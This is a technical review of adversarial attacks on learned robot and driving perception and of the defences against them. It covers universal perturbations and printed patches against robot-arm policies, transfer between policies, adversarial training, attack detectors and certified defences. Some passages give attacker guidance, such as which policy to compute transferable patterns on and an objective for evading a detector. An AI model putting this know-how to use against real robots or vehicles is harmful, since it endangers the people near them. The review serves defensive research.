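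A second experiment gives better evidence that the difference is real. Yu and colleagues trained versions of both networks to name a sign's colour, shape, symbol and text, then attacked one task at a time. The colour attack computed on the transformer raised the ResNet's colour error from 8.6% to 29.1%, about half the rise caused by the attack computed on the ResNet itself. The ResNet attack raised the transformer's colour error only from 7.6% to 10.2%. An attacker who doesn't know which network a car uses might therefore do better by computing patterns on a transformer, although no one has tested these patterns on printed signs.

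## One fixed image perturbation against learned robot-arm policies

Gradient attacks usually compute a new change for every image, which is often too slow for a moving robot. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) reports an attack that took 1.3 to 1.8 seconds to compute for each prediction of a Diffusion Policy. An arm that acts 20 times a second carries out at least 26 actions in that time. A universal perturbation, one fixed pattern computed in advance for many different images, avoids the delay.

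Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one fixed pattern can change an ImageNet network's answers on many different images. They computed a pattern from 10,000 training images, changing each pixel value by at most 10 of the 255 brightness steps. It changed ResNet-152's answers on 84.0% of new images, and between 45.5% and 50.5% of the answers of five other networks. On GoogLeNet, a universal pattern moved most images into a few dominant classes.

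For a robot policy, the attacker looks for the pattern δ that makes the following average as large as possible:

average over s and a of L(π(s + δ), a), subject to max|δ| ≤ ε

Here s is a camera image, a is the demonstrated action, π is the policy, L is its training loss and ε is the perturbation budget. The pattern δ is the same for every image, so it may push the robot's actions in the same direction in every frame. A closed loop does not correct a constant error.

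### Five policies under attack

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, tested universal perturbations on five behaviour-cloning methods:

- Vanilla behaviour cloning predicts one action directly from the current observation.
- LSTM-GMM keeps a memory of earlier observations and predicts a probability distribution with several peaks, so that it can represent different ways of doing a task.
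- Implicit behaviour cloning scores many candidate actions and picks the one that fits the observation best.
- Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a sequence of actions.
- VQ-BeT translates short action sequences into codes, predicts the codes with a transformer and then adds a fine correction.

All five use a ResNet-18 as their image encoder. The simulated tasks were Lift (a cube), Can, and Square (a square nut). The attacker altered the 84-pixel images from the front and wrist cameras, but not the arm's position readings. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/256 of the brightness range, about four times the usual limit on ImageNet. The table shows success rates over 150 trials, without and with the attack.

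| Method | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 0.97 → 0.07 | 0.76 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.95 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.00 |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.01 |
| VQ-BeT | 1.00 → 0.41 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.59 → 0.02 |

Random noise within the same budget left Diffusion Policy almost unharmed, with success rates of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.96. The noise was a little weaker than the budget allowed, because its values were spread evenly between the negative and positive limits, which made the average size of a change half the limit. Even so, the fall from 0.96 to 0.01 on Square must come mainly from the design of the pattern.

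The figure of 0.47 for Diffusion Policy on Lift is much less certain. It is the average of three runs of 50 trials each, with a standard deviation of 0.34 between runs. Chance differences in the starting positions would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so the attack evidently worked far better in some runs than in others.

Implicit behaviour cloning seems robust on Can and Square only because it almost never succeeded there even without the perturbation. Its small drop in success on Lift is better evidence of robustness. Kalra and colleagues suspect that training on many candidate actions makes the method less sensitive to a fixed pattern. Another possible explanation is that the attack is weak. The pattern raises the training loss, but the robot chooses its action by a separate search over candidates, and a higher loss does not necessarily change which candidate it chooses.

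Kalra and colleagues also conclude that implicit methods, in which they include Diffusion Policy, are more robust than explicit ones. Their evidence comes mostly from Lift, the easiest task, where VQ-BeT, an explicit method, did about as well as Diffusion Policy. Diffusion Policy failed almost completely on the other two tasks.

The tasks also differ in how much error they tolerate. Lift only requires the arm to raise the cube above a certain height, while Square requires it to line up a nut with a peg. The same error in the predicted movement can therefore be harmless in Lift but cause failure in Square. Success rates alone do not show whether the pattern caused larger prediction errors on Square or whether the task tolerated less error.

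### Transfer from one policy to another

To test transfer, Kalra and colleagues computed a pattern on one policy and applied it to others, including policies trained separately with the same method. Patterns computed on Diffusion Policy generally did the most damage. The next table compares their effect with that of random noise.

| Policy under attack | Lift: noise → pattern | Can: noise → pattern | Square: noise → pattern |
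|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 1.00 → 0.93 | 0.72 → 0.01 | 0.64 → 0.04 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.41 → 0.16 | 0.83 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.00 |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Diffusion Policy, trained separately | 1.00 → 0.97 | 0.99 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.12 |
| VQ-BeT | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.93 → 0.50 | 0.68 → 0.22 |

On Can and Square, the patterns transferred well to every method that could do the task. On Lift, they did little harm to any method except LSTM-GMM, and random noise alone lowered that method's success from 0.95 to 0.41. The headline result, that transferred attacks reduce success on Lift by up to 88%, refers to LSTM-GMM's fall from 0.95 to 0.11 under a pattern computed on implicit behaviour cloning. Measured from the success rate under random noise, the reduction is 73%.

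Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. On Square, patterns computed on the other four methods left Diffusion Policy with success rates of 0.87 to 0.93, close to the 0.96 it achieved under random noise. On Can, its success rates under patterns from the same four methods ranged from 0.31 to 0.88. An attacker who doesn't know which of these five methods a robot uses would therefore do best to compute the pattern on Diffusion Policy.

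### Is the shared ResNet-18 to blame?

All five methods use the same encoder design, a ResNet-18, but each policy trained its encoder end to end with its own action head. The encoders therefore have different weights and may have learned different features, so the shared design does not establish that the backbone is the common weakness. Kalra and colleagues leave open whether transfer comes from shared visual features, similar architectures, similar losses or similar behaviour in the task.

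In the Lift experiments, perturbations were much less effective against a separately trained copy of the policy they were designed for. Diffusion Policy's success rate fell to 0.47 when the attacker had the policy's weights, but only to 0.97 on the copy. For vanilla behaviour cloning, the success rates were 0.07 and 0.77. Each copy had the same architecture, loss and task as the original, so much of the drop in success must have depended on the specific weights the attacker used.

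Chen and colleagues argue that their attacks on Diffusion Policy work by disturbing the encoder. They compared the features of 1,000 images before and after an attack and found that successful attacks shifted the features far more than random noise did. We would expect this from almost any attack on the images, since the pixels affect the actions only through the encoder. The result doesn't show that a different encoder would have resisted the attacks.

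The same study contains evidence that the head matters too. The two versions of Diffusion Policy use the same type of encoder, but one removes noise from the actions with a transformer and the other with a convolutional network. At a budget of 0.03, or about 8 brightness steps, a fixed pattern lowered success on Square from 0.92 to 0.04 for the transformer version, and from 0.94 to 0.62 for the convolutional one. On Can, both versions fell to 0.10 or less. The encoders also had different weights, so the head may have had part of its effect by influencing those weights during training.

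A decisive experiment would vary the encoder and the head separately. It could train all five heads on one frozen ResNet-18, then on a second ResNet-18 with different weights, and then on a vision transformer of similar size and pretraining. If patterns transferred between heads on the same encoder, but not between encoders with the same type of head, the encoder's features would be the cause. If transfer depended on the head instead, the loss or the way of choosing actions would be a better explanation. The vision transformer would test whether convolution plays a role. The tests should also record how far each pattern changes the predicted actions, because a robot may still complete an easy task when a pattern transfers.

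### Evidence from other encoders

Work on other encoders partly answers the question, although it mostly uses visible patches instead of faint changes to the whole image. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) computed a surface texture for an object to draw a simulated gripper away from its goal. They computed it using a policy with a ResNet-18 encoder that had learned to reach for a soup can by reinforcement learning. That policy failed in 81% of trials. With other encoders, the policy failed in 78% (ResNet-34) and 70% (VGG-16 and Inception-v3). Transfer therefore doesn't require residual blocks, but all four encoders are convolutional, and the task and training method were the same throughout.

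Policies with transformer encoders are also vulnerable. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed one patch using the vision-language-action model OpenVLA. When they applied it to OpenVLA-OFT, a version with a different fine-tuning recipe, average success on the simulated LIBERO tasks fell from 98.25% to 5.75%.

Part of the method pushes the encoder's features away from their normal values. A harder transfer test used a patch computed on a model trained with real-world recordings. In that test, the robots' task success rate was 61.5% under the full method and 85.75% without the feature-shifting part. This supports the idea that patches transfer through shared features, at least between models that descend from the same pretrained weights. The results table labels the test "physical", but the robots under attack were simulated.

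In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) computed patches using only the encoders, without access to the part of the model that chooses actions. These patches also substantially increased failures, so an attacker may need only the public backbone.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to the decisive experiment in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*. They replaced the weights of OpenVLA-OFT's visual encoder with weights from adversarial training on other tasks and left the rest of the policy unchanged. The table shows success rates on two LIBERO task sets with patches in both camera views.

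| Encoder and attack | Goal tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Changed encoder, same patches | 95.4% | 79.4% |
| Changed encoder, patches computed anew | 81.2% | 46.6% |

The last row is the fairest measure, because the patches in the second row target an encoder that has since been replaced. Even so, changing only the encoder's weights raised success by 59 points on the Goal tasks and 37 points on the Long tasks. Much of this model's weakness therefore lies in what its encoder has learned. The encoder is a transformer, so the weakness doesn't require convolution. None of these studies compares a ResNet with a matched transformer under the same attack, so they don't show which is easier to fool.

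### From the camera stream to real objects

Kalra and colleagues added their patterns digitally to simulated camera images. Each pattern covers the whole image and stays at the same pixels while the wrist camera moves, which no object on the table could do. To use one on a real arm, an attacker would need access to the camera stream. Yin and colleagues also relied on such access in June 2026, but they steered diffusion policies rather than only disrupting them, including on a physical wheeled robot.

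A patch lying in the scene is more realistic. Chen and colleagues placed 6 cm square patches on the simulated table and compared computed patterns with random ones. They measured each success rate over 50 trials.

| Task and version of Diffusion Policy | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, convolutional | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lift, transformer | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
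| Can, convolutional | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Can, transformer | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Square, convolutional | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Square, transformer | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Hanging up a tool, convolutional | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Hanging up a tool, transformer | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The computed patch did far more harm than the random one only on the Can task. On the tool task, a random patch alone lowered the transformer version's success rate from 0.86 to 0.12. Much of the damage on tasks other than Can therefore resembles the effect of an unfamiliar object on the table, which is a distribution shift rather than a successful attack.

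Lee and colleagues tested their textures on a real robot, a Fetch with a camera on its wrist. They printed the textures on a cube and a cylinder and ran 120 trials in two settings. The arm failed to reach its goal in 82 trials, and in 71 it moved to the printed object instead. Failure rates in the four combinations of object and setting ranged from 60% to 77%, compared with 81% to 85% in simulation.

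The published real-robot results include no trials with plain versions of the same objects, so they do not show how many failures the pattern caused. In simulation, a texture that was not computed to attract the gripper caused failure in only 15% of trials, which suggests that an odd-looking object alone does not explain most of the failures. The task was also easy, since coming within 10 cm of an object counted as reaching it. A policy that has to grasp or insert something might fail more often, with or without an attack.

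A wrist camera makes flat patches less effective because it often sees them at a steep angle. Lee and colleagues compared a flat patch with a textured object in simulation, at viewing angles of 70° to 90° from the vertical. The patch drew the gripper towards it in 10.6% of trials, and the textured object did so in 34.2%.

Printed patches can also defeat policies on other real arms. In trials with a PiPER arm, Zhang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 20.3% with the patches in view, which rose to 45.8% after they changed the encoder's weights. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) studies patches designed to look natural and so be less conspicuous, including in a black-box setting where the attacker sees only the policy's predicted actions.

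## Adversarial training and attack detection in driving and mobile robots

The encoder weights that protected robot arms against patches came from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack alters again at every training step. This is the most widely studied defence against computed attacks, but it tends to make a network less accurate on ordinary images, which make up nearly all of the visual input to a car or delivery robot.

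### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a small average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a small loss even after the worst change an attacker can make to each image:

minimise over θ: average over i of max L(f(x(i) + μ), y(i)), where max|μ| ≤ ε

Here f is the network, x(i) is an image with label y(i), L is the loss, μ is the pixel change and ε is the perturbation budget. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of normal size, so each training step runs a short gradient attack instead.

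Adversarial training discourages the network from using fragile patterns, such as a faint texture that an attacker can reverse. A weight on that texture raises the correct class's score on a clean image but lowers it under attack, so training pushes the weight towards zero. The network keeps its weight on patterns the attacker can barely change, such as a pedestrian's outline. If a parked van hides most of that outline, the network can't fall back on texture as an ordinary network can.

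This suggests that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, as Tsipras et al. also concluded from theory. Yet Hesse and colleagues found that accuracy and adversarial robustness tend to rise together across their 326 models. The two findings are compatible because newer networks can be better at both, even if adversarial training makes each one less accurate than it would otherwise be.

An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass. An attack with k steps adds k more of each, so adversarial training takes about k + 1 times as long. With three attack steps per image, the 110-hour ResNet-50 recipe of Wightman and colleagues would take roughly 440 hours. A faster method reuses a pixel change from the previous training step. The change is slightly out of date, but training on it still improves robustness. Adversarial training is attractive for robots because the finished network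 runs as fast as one trained normally.

### Clean and robust accuracy on RobustBench

The RobustBench model table from Croce and colleagues lists ImageNet networks at a budget of 4/255. All but the first network below had adversarial training.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 52.9% | 25.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 35.0% |
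| ConvNeXt-T, changed first layers | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| ViT-S, changed first layers | 72.6% | 48.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, changed first layers | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| ViT-B, changed first layers | 76.3% | 54.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Swin-L | 78.6% | 59.7% |

Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about 12 points. ConvNeXt-T is nearly the same size but scores 9 points higher on clean images and 14 points higher under attack. The two models' training recipes differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of architecture alone. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization (2026)* describes the same problem in another set of robust models, where ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and a simpler optimiser than ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

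Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the single convolution that cuts an image into patches with a stack of smaller ones, which made the networks more robust. Among the four networks with changed first layers, the ConvNeXts are about 1.5 points ahead of the transformers under attack at both sizes. Large patches had helped the convolutional networks of Wang, Bai and colleagues against corruption, so the best first layer may depend on whether the images are attacked or corrupted.

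The robust ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are more accurate on clean images than an ordinary ResNet-50. A designer with enough computing power could therefore replace a ResNet-50 with either network without losing accuracy on ImageNet, but ConvNeXt-L has almost eight times as many parameters.

Reporting a robust network's clean accuracy without that of its ordinary version hides how much accuracy was lost. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared RobustBench's 30 ImageNet models with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average. This may underestimate the loss, because the comparison uses the original training recipes for standard networks such as ResNet-50. Wightman and colleagues reached 80.4% with an ordinary ResNet-50, which is 16 points above the robust version.

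The loss also depends on the data. Among exact architecture matches, the loss averaged 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has as many training images but ten times as many classes. Robot datasets are often small, so the loss may be larger on them than on ImageNet.

In July 2026, the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. Bunzel lists a variant of Swin-L at 62.1% robust accuracy, while Croce and colleagues give 58.9% for what appears to be the same model. The lower figure is safer because any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. That result took far more resources, with a billion-parameter model and a dataset of a billion images, so it shows what scale can achieve but is of little use for a small robot.

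### A robot that reads gestures

A 2021 paper by Lechner and others concluded that adversarial training was not ready for robots because it made them perform worse overall. A year later, Lechner and colleagues trained 456 models on three tasks to test whether newer methods had changed this.

In one task, a network classifies a person's gestures to switch a mobile robot between idle, enable and disable modes. The dataset has only 2,029 images, so the team fine-tuned pretrained ResNets and vision transformers. They varied the perturbation budget used in training from 0 to 8 brightness steps and repeated each run with five random seeds. Some runs added adversarial weight perturbation, which also shifts the network's weights in a direction that increases the loss during training. This favours solutions that are less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

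Each cell in the table gives test accuracy on unaltered images, then robust accuracy under a repeated gradient attack with a budget of 8.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-Small | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% / 2.3% | 94.1% / 0.8% | 85.9% / 20.8% |
| Budget 1 | 86.1% / 18.9% | 84.6% / 21.3% | 89.9% / 35.3% |
| Budget 2 | 76.0% / 55.3% | 83.3% / 48.0% | 89.6% / 67.1% |
| Budget 4 | 68.6% / 77.0% | 75.2% / 72.3% | 71.0% / 77.4% |
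| Budget 8 | 51.8% / 60.7% | 41.1% / 43.9% | 47.2% / 58.0% |
| Budget 4, weight perturbation | 67.7% / 75.0% | 85.5% / 58.3% | 86.3% / 73.9% |
| Budget 8, weight perturbation | 41.4% / 47.6% | 66.6% / 61.4% | 88.9% / 89.7% |

At budget 4, ResNet-50's accuracy is 77.0% under attack and 68.6% without one, but the two figures come from different sets of images. On a single set, accuracy could not be higher under attack, because an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network also classifies it correctly when unaltered. The team measured robust accuracy on about 200 validation images set aside from the original recordings, and accuracy without an attack on 459 new images collected separately to resemble real use. The fall from 93.5% to 68.6% therefore includes any weakness on new recordings. The size of that part is unknown because the team does not report clean accuracy on the validation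 images.

Scores near 42% on the test images and 44% on the validation images probably mean that training failed. Idle gestures make up 41% of the test set and 45% of the original dataset, so a network that always predicts "idle" would score about the same. ResNet-101 scored only this well at budgets of 4 and 8. Its 44% robust accuracy is not evidence of robustness, since an attack can't lower the accuracy of a network that predicts the same class for every image.

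ViT-Large provides the strongest evidence that a network can become robust without losing accuracy. Trained with weight perturbation and a budget of 8, it scored 88.9% on the new images and 89.7% under attack, compared with 85.9% and 20.8% after ordinary training. Results varied by about 3 points between seeds, so the gain on the new images could be chance, but there is no sign of a loss. ViT-Large was still about 5 points less accurate than the best ordinary networks, and it has 304 million parameters, compared with 24 million for ResNet-50.

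A theoretical result by Bubeck and Sellke may explain why size matters. Fitting n training examples takes about n parameters, but by their result, fitting them smoothly takes about n times d, where d is the number of input values. For 1,826 training images of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, that is about 359 million parameters, close to the size of ViT-Large. The match may be a coincidence, since real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Size did not help the ResNets in the same way. At budget 2, all three ResNet sizes scored about 76% on the test images, while the transformers' scores rose with size from 83.3% to 89.6%.

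Lechner and colleagues conclude that the lost accuracy still outweighs the gained robustness by an order of magnitude. Their table does not support this if both count equally, because ResNet-50 gained 75 points under attack and lost 25 without one. The verdict depends on how often attacks happen. If a share p of images is under attack, overall accuracy is

(1 − p) × test accuracy + p × robust accuracy

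Ordinary training is better for ResNet-50 until p reaches about 25%. ViT-Large with weight perturbation overtakes the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 when p is about 5%. These thresholds are rough because the two accuracies come from different images. They also weight all errors equally, although an attacker can wait for the moment when an error does the most harm. But experiments with the real robot suggested that the network needs more than 90% validation accuracy for the robot to work acceptably, so a network that misclassifies a third of new gestures is of little use even if it resists every attack.

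### More crashes in autumn and at night

The driving task used small custom networks instead of ResNets: a convolutional network with 440,000 parameters, a larger one with 7.7 million and a vision transformer with 2.0 million. Each received images of 160 by 48 pixels and predicted the curvature of the road ahead. The networks learned from recordings of a human driving in summer and winter. They then drove in VISTA, a simulator built from real driving data, where leaving the road counted as a crash.

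Lechner and colleagues ran 100 drives in each of four conditions for every network and training budget from 0 to 8. In summer and winter, most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 drives without a crash. No network drove safely at the larger budgets. The larger convolutional network and the transformer performed best under heavy adversarial training. SiLU, a smooth activation function that had helped in image classification, made driving worse.

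The training data did not include autumn or night conditions. Adversarially trained networks crashed more often than ordinarily trained ones in these conditions, especially in autumn, and none could handle them. Across all four conditions, ordinary training gave the best driving.

No one attacked the networks during these drives, so the results show only how much adversarial training worsens normal driving. A full comparison would also count crashes under attack, where the normally trained networks might do much worse. The networks were also tiny by current standards. The result is strong evidence against adversarial training for such small driving networks, but weaker evidence about a pretrained ResNet-50 or a large transformer.

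### The apparent conflict with ImageNet results

Hesse and colleagues compared 11 ordinary networks with adversarially trained versions and concluded that adversarial training improves robustness to images from other domains, such as sketches and silhouettes. This seems to contradict the driving result. Their robustness scores are relative to clean accuracy, so the last column gives a rough estimate of actual accuracy, which is the average robustness score multiplied by the average clean accuracy.

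| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Estimated accuracy on changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
| Out-of-domain robustness | 0.60 | 0.63 | 49% → 47% |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.62 | 54% → 46% |

The out-of-domain ratio rose by 0.03, which was not statistically significant, while clean accuracy fell by 0.08. The networks therefore probably recognised slightly fewer of the shifted images after adversarial training. Much of the conflict disappears when the measure is how many shifted images the networks recognise.

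The RobustBench corruption table shows the same pattern. A standard ResNet-50 classifies 39.5% of ImageNet-C images correctly, while an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2, a wider variant, classifies 36.1%. The adversarially trained network does, however, keep a slightly larger share of its accuracy on clean images.

The effect of adversarial training also depends on the kind of shift. Sketches and silhouettes remove texture but keep outlines, which suits a network that has learned to ignore fragile texture. Night and fog lower contrast, which may weaken the broad patterns that a robust network still relies on. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training still helped on average across all of CIFAR-10's corruptions.

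Driving also happens in a closed loop, where small steering errors can add up. Measuring prediction errors on recorded autumn images would show how much of the harm comes from the network and how much from errors adding up in the loop. Training a ResNet-50 and a large transformer for the same drives would test whether network size explains the rest.

### A much smaller cost in newer robot-arm studies

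The newest evidence comes from robot arms rather than vehicles. Xu and colleagues proposed fine-tuning the visual encoder of a vision-language-action model on images containing adversarial patches, and Zhang and colleagues tested this defence in November 2026. The table gives success rates for the policy OpenVLA-OFT on two simulated task sets, Goal and Long, with patches in both camera views.

| Encoder | No attack | Fixed patches | Patches computed anew |
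|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.2% / 93.2% | 22.2% / 10.0% | 22.2% / 10.0% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned on the same tasks | 96.4% / 92.6% | 96.2% / 85.2% | 85.4% / 43.8% |
| With changes learned on one other task set | 93.0% / 90.2% | 87.2% / 68.6% | 72.6% / 34.6% |

Fine-tuning on the same tasks lowered the success rate without an attack by less than one percentage point, or three or four of 500 trials. This is a far better trade-off than in the gesture study. The encoder is a large pretrained transformer, and the patches cover only part of the view. However, the trials without an attack used familiar simulated scenes, so they do not show whether the fine-tuned encoder would cope with new lighting, under which the driving networks failed.

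The protection also transfers poorly to attacks not used in training. On the older OpenVLA model, the same kind of fine-tuning raised success on the Goal tasks from 0% to 60.4% under the patches used in training, but only to 2.8% under a different patch attack. Another training method, SARF, reached 74.6% and 73.0% under the two attacks. A designer therefore has to test a defence on attacks it was not trained on.

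Fine-tuning takes 50,000 steps for each new set of tasks. To avoid repeating it, Zhang and colleagues subtract the original encoder's weights from the robust encoder's weights, then add the difference to the encoder of another policy with the same design. Simply averaging the differences from two task sets works poorly because they are almost perpendicular, and the average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is only about 71% as long as each. Rescaling the average to the original length produced the encoder that protected the robot arms in the earlier comparison. Under fixed patches on the Goal tasks, it did almost 19 points better than simple averaging, with no loss on clean images.

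### Detecting attacked images

A robot could instead keep its ordinary network and check each image for signs of an attack. Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) propose a detector built on a frozen ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*. They trained only a new final layer with 102 outputs, then copied the weights of its first two outputs into a two-class detector. The paper does not explain why those two outputs should separate clean images from attacked images.

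The paper gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so its results do not show that the detector works. The main table shows how much FGSM harms a segmentation network, whose overlap score falls from 1.00 to 0.48 at a perturbation budget of 0.02 and to 0.10 at a budget of 0.10. Most validation accuracies in the early training rounds are 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, as they would be with only about three images, so the claim that ResNet-50 is more robust than ResNet-18 is also poorly supported.

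Sharawy and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knows about the detector, though they cite earlier work that got around ten detection methods. Such an attacker looks for a pixel change μ that makes the following as large as possible:

L(f(x + μ), y) − λD(x + μ)

Here D is the detector's alarm score and λ sets how strongly the attacker avoids raising it. If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can follow its gradient as easily as that of the main network. Such a detector gives no guarantee, but it takes little computation. A ResNet-18 needs only one extra pass per image, and a robot that already computes the same frozen features needs to run only the small final layer.

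False alarms can make even a fast detector impractical. At 30 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 18 false alarms a minute. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces this number, but by less than if successive frames were independent. If the robot stops at every alarm, an attacker can also stop it by triggering the detector.

A check that uses another sensor is harder to evade. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) found that patches that work across many tasks also distort how a policy's encoder represents the robot's own arm. Some patches create features that resemble a second arm, while others suppress the features of the real one. The patches don't affect the joint sensors, so the robot can use those to calculate where its arm should appear in the image.

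The method compares the features of each image patch with typical arm features and typical background features. It converts the results into weights π(k) that add up to 1 and show where the encoder "sees" an arm. The alarm score is

D = √(Σ π(k) d(k)²)

where d(k) is the distance from patch k to the nearest place where the arm should be. If all the weight lies on the arm, D is 0. If a tenth of it lies on a sticker 10 units away, D is √(0.1 × 100), or about 3.2. Above a threshold, the method hides the most suspicious patches from the encoder's attention layers.

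Wang and colleagues tested attackers who knew of the defence. One attack preserved the arm's features and another kept D small, and both became less effective at disrupting the robot. This is encouraging but not a guarantee, since a better attack might both evade the defence and disrupt the robot. The check needs no extra training and little computation, but finding the suspicious patches takes repeated gradient calculations, which could slow the robot while a sticker is in view.

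The method needs a calibrated camera with the robot's body in view. A forward-facing car camera usually captures little or none of the car, so a vehicle would need a different comparison, such as between camera and lidar data.

### A guarantee for a lidar robot

Certified training gives a mathematical guarantee instead of a test against known attacks. Lechner and colleagues tried it on a mobile robot whose network maps 541 lidar distances to one of seven actions, such as moving forward or staying in place. They aimed to train a network that never selects a forward movement when the lidar shows an obstacle ahead.

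The method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, then 2a − b must lie between 1 and 4. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every output score. If the highest possible score for moving forward is below the lowest possible score for another action, moving forward cannot be the top-scoring action for any input in the range. The computed ranges become wider than the true ones as they pass through the layers, so training has to keep them narrow.

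The team defined three increasingly strict safety levels. The best network without a guarantee reached 85.7% validation accuracy, compared with 78.7%, 78.5% and 53.9% for the best networks guaranteed at each level, all below the 80% that the robot needs to perform acceptably. Certified training also took 2,000 passes through the data instead of 20. Once trained, the network needs no extra computation, so it can run at the normal rate. The guarantee covers only the network's response to a lidar reading, so the robot can still hit something that the laser misses.

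### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee for image classifiers that are too large for range calculations. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class would receive at least a share p of the votes, no pixel change shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The guarantee is that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. RobustBench normally excludes random defences, but Croce and colleagues make an exception for those with provable guarantees and name the work of Cohen et al. (2019) as an example.

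The protected changes are small. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard image, alters each value by less than half a brightness step (1/255). Changing every value by 4/255 gives a length of 6.1, about ten times R, and a sticker of 50 by 50 pixels can reach a length of 87. The network also has to classify noisy images well, which usually lowers its accuracy on clean ones.

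Live certification is too slow for most robots. The vote only estimates p, and even if the network gives the same answer for every noisy copy, it takes about 690 copies to be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.99. At 30 frames per second, each camera would need almost 21,000 passes through the network every second. This method is practical for certifying recorded images in a laboratory. A robot can take a vote over a few noisy copies, but the resulting guarantee is much weaker.

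### Certified defences against patches

A guarantee against stickers has to allow any change at all within a limited area. One approach classifies many narrow vertical bands of the image separately and counts their votes. A patch m pixels wide can overlap at most m + s − 1 bands of width s. Each of these bands can take one vote from the leading class and give it to a rival, so the result is safe if

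lead > 2(m + s − 1)

Suppose a classifier votes once for each 19-pixel-wide band of a 224-pixel-wide image, with a band starting at every column. A patch 32 pixels wide can change at most 50 of the 224 votes, which reduces the leading class's margin by at most 100. A lead of more than 100 votes therefore guarantees that the patch cannot change the prediction, whatever it shows and wherever it is. This method lowers accuracy because each vote relies on a narrow strip that may contain little of the object.

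This defence needs 224 small classifications per image, or 6,720 a second at 30 frames per second. Using only every eighth band reduces this to 840 a second, which is more realistic for a robot with a fast onboard computer. A patch can then affect at most 7 of the 28 bands, so the lead must be more than 14.

On traffic signs, the required vote lead quickly becomes very large as stickers get bigger. If a car crops a 76 cm stop sign and enlarges it to 224 pixels, a 20 cm sticker is about 59 pixels wide at any distance. With all 224 bands voting, the lead must exceed 154 votes. Several separate stickers violate the assumption of a single patch, and a poster over the whole sign leaves no band unaffected.
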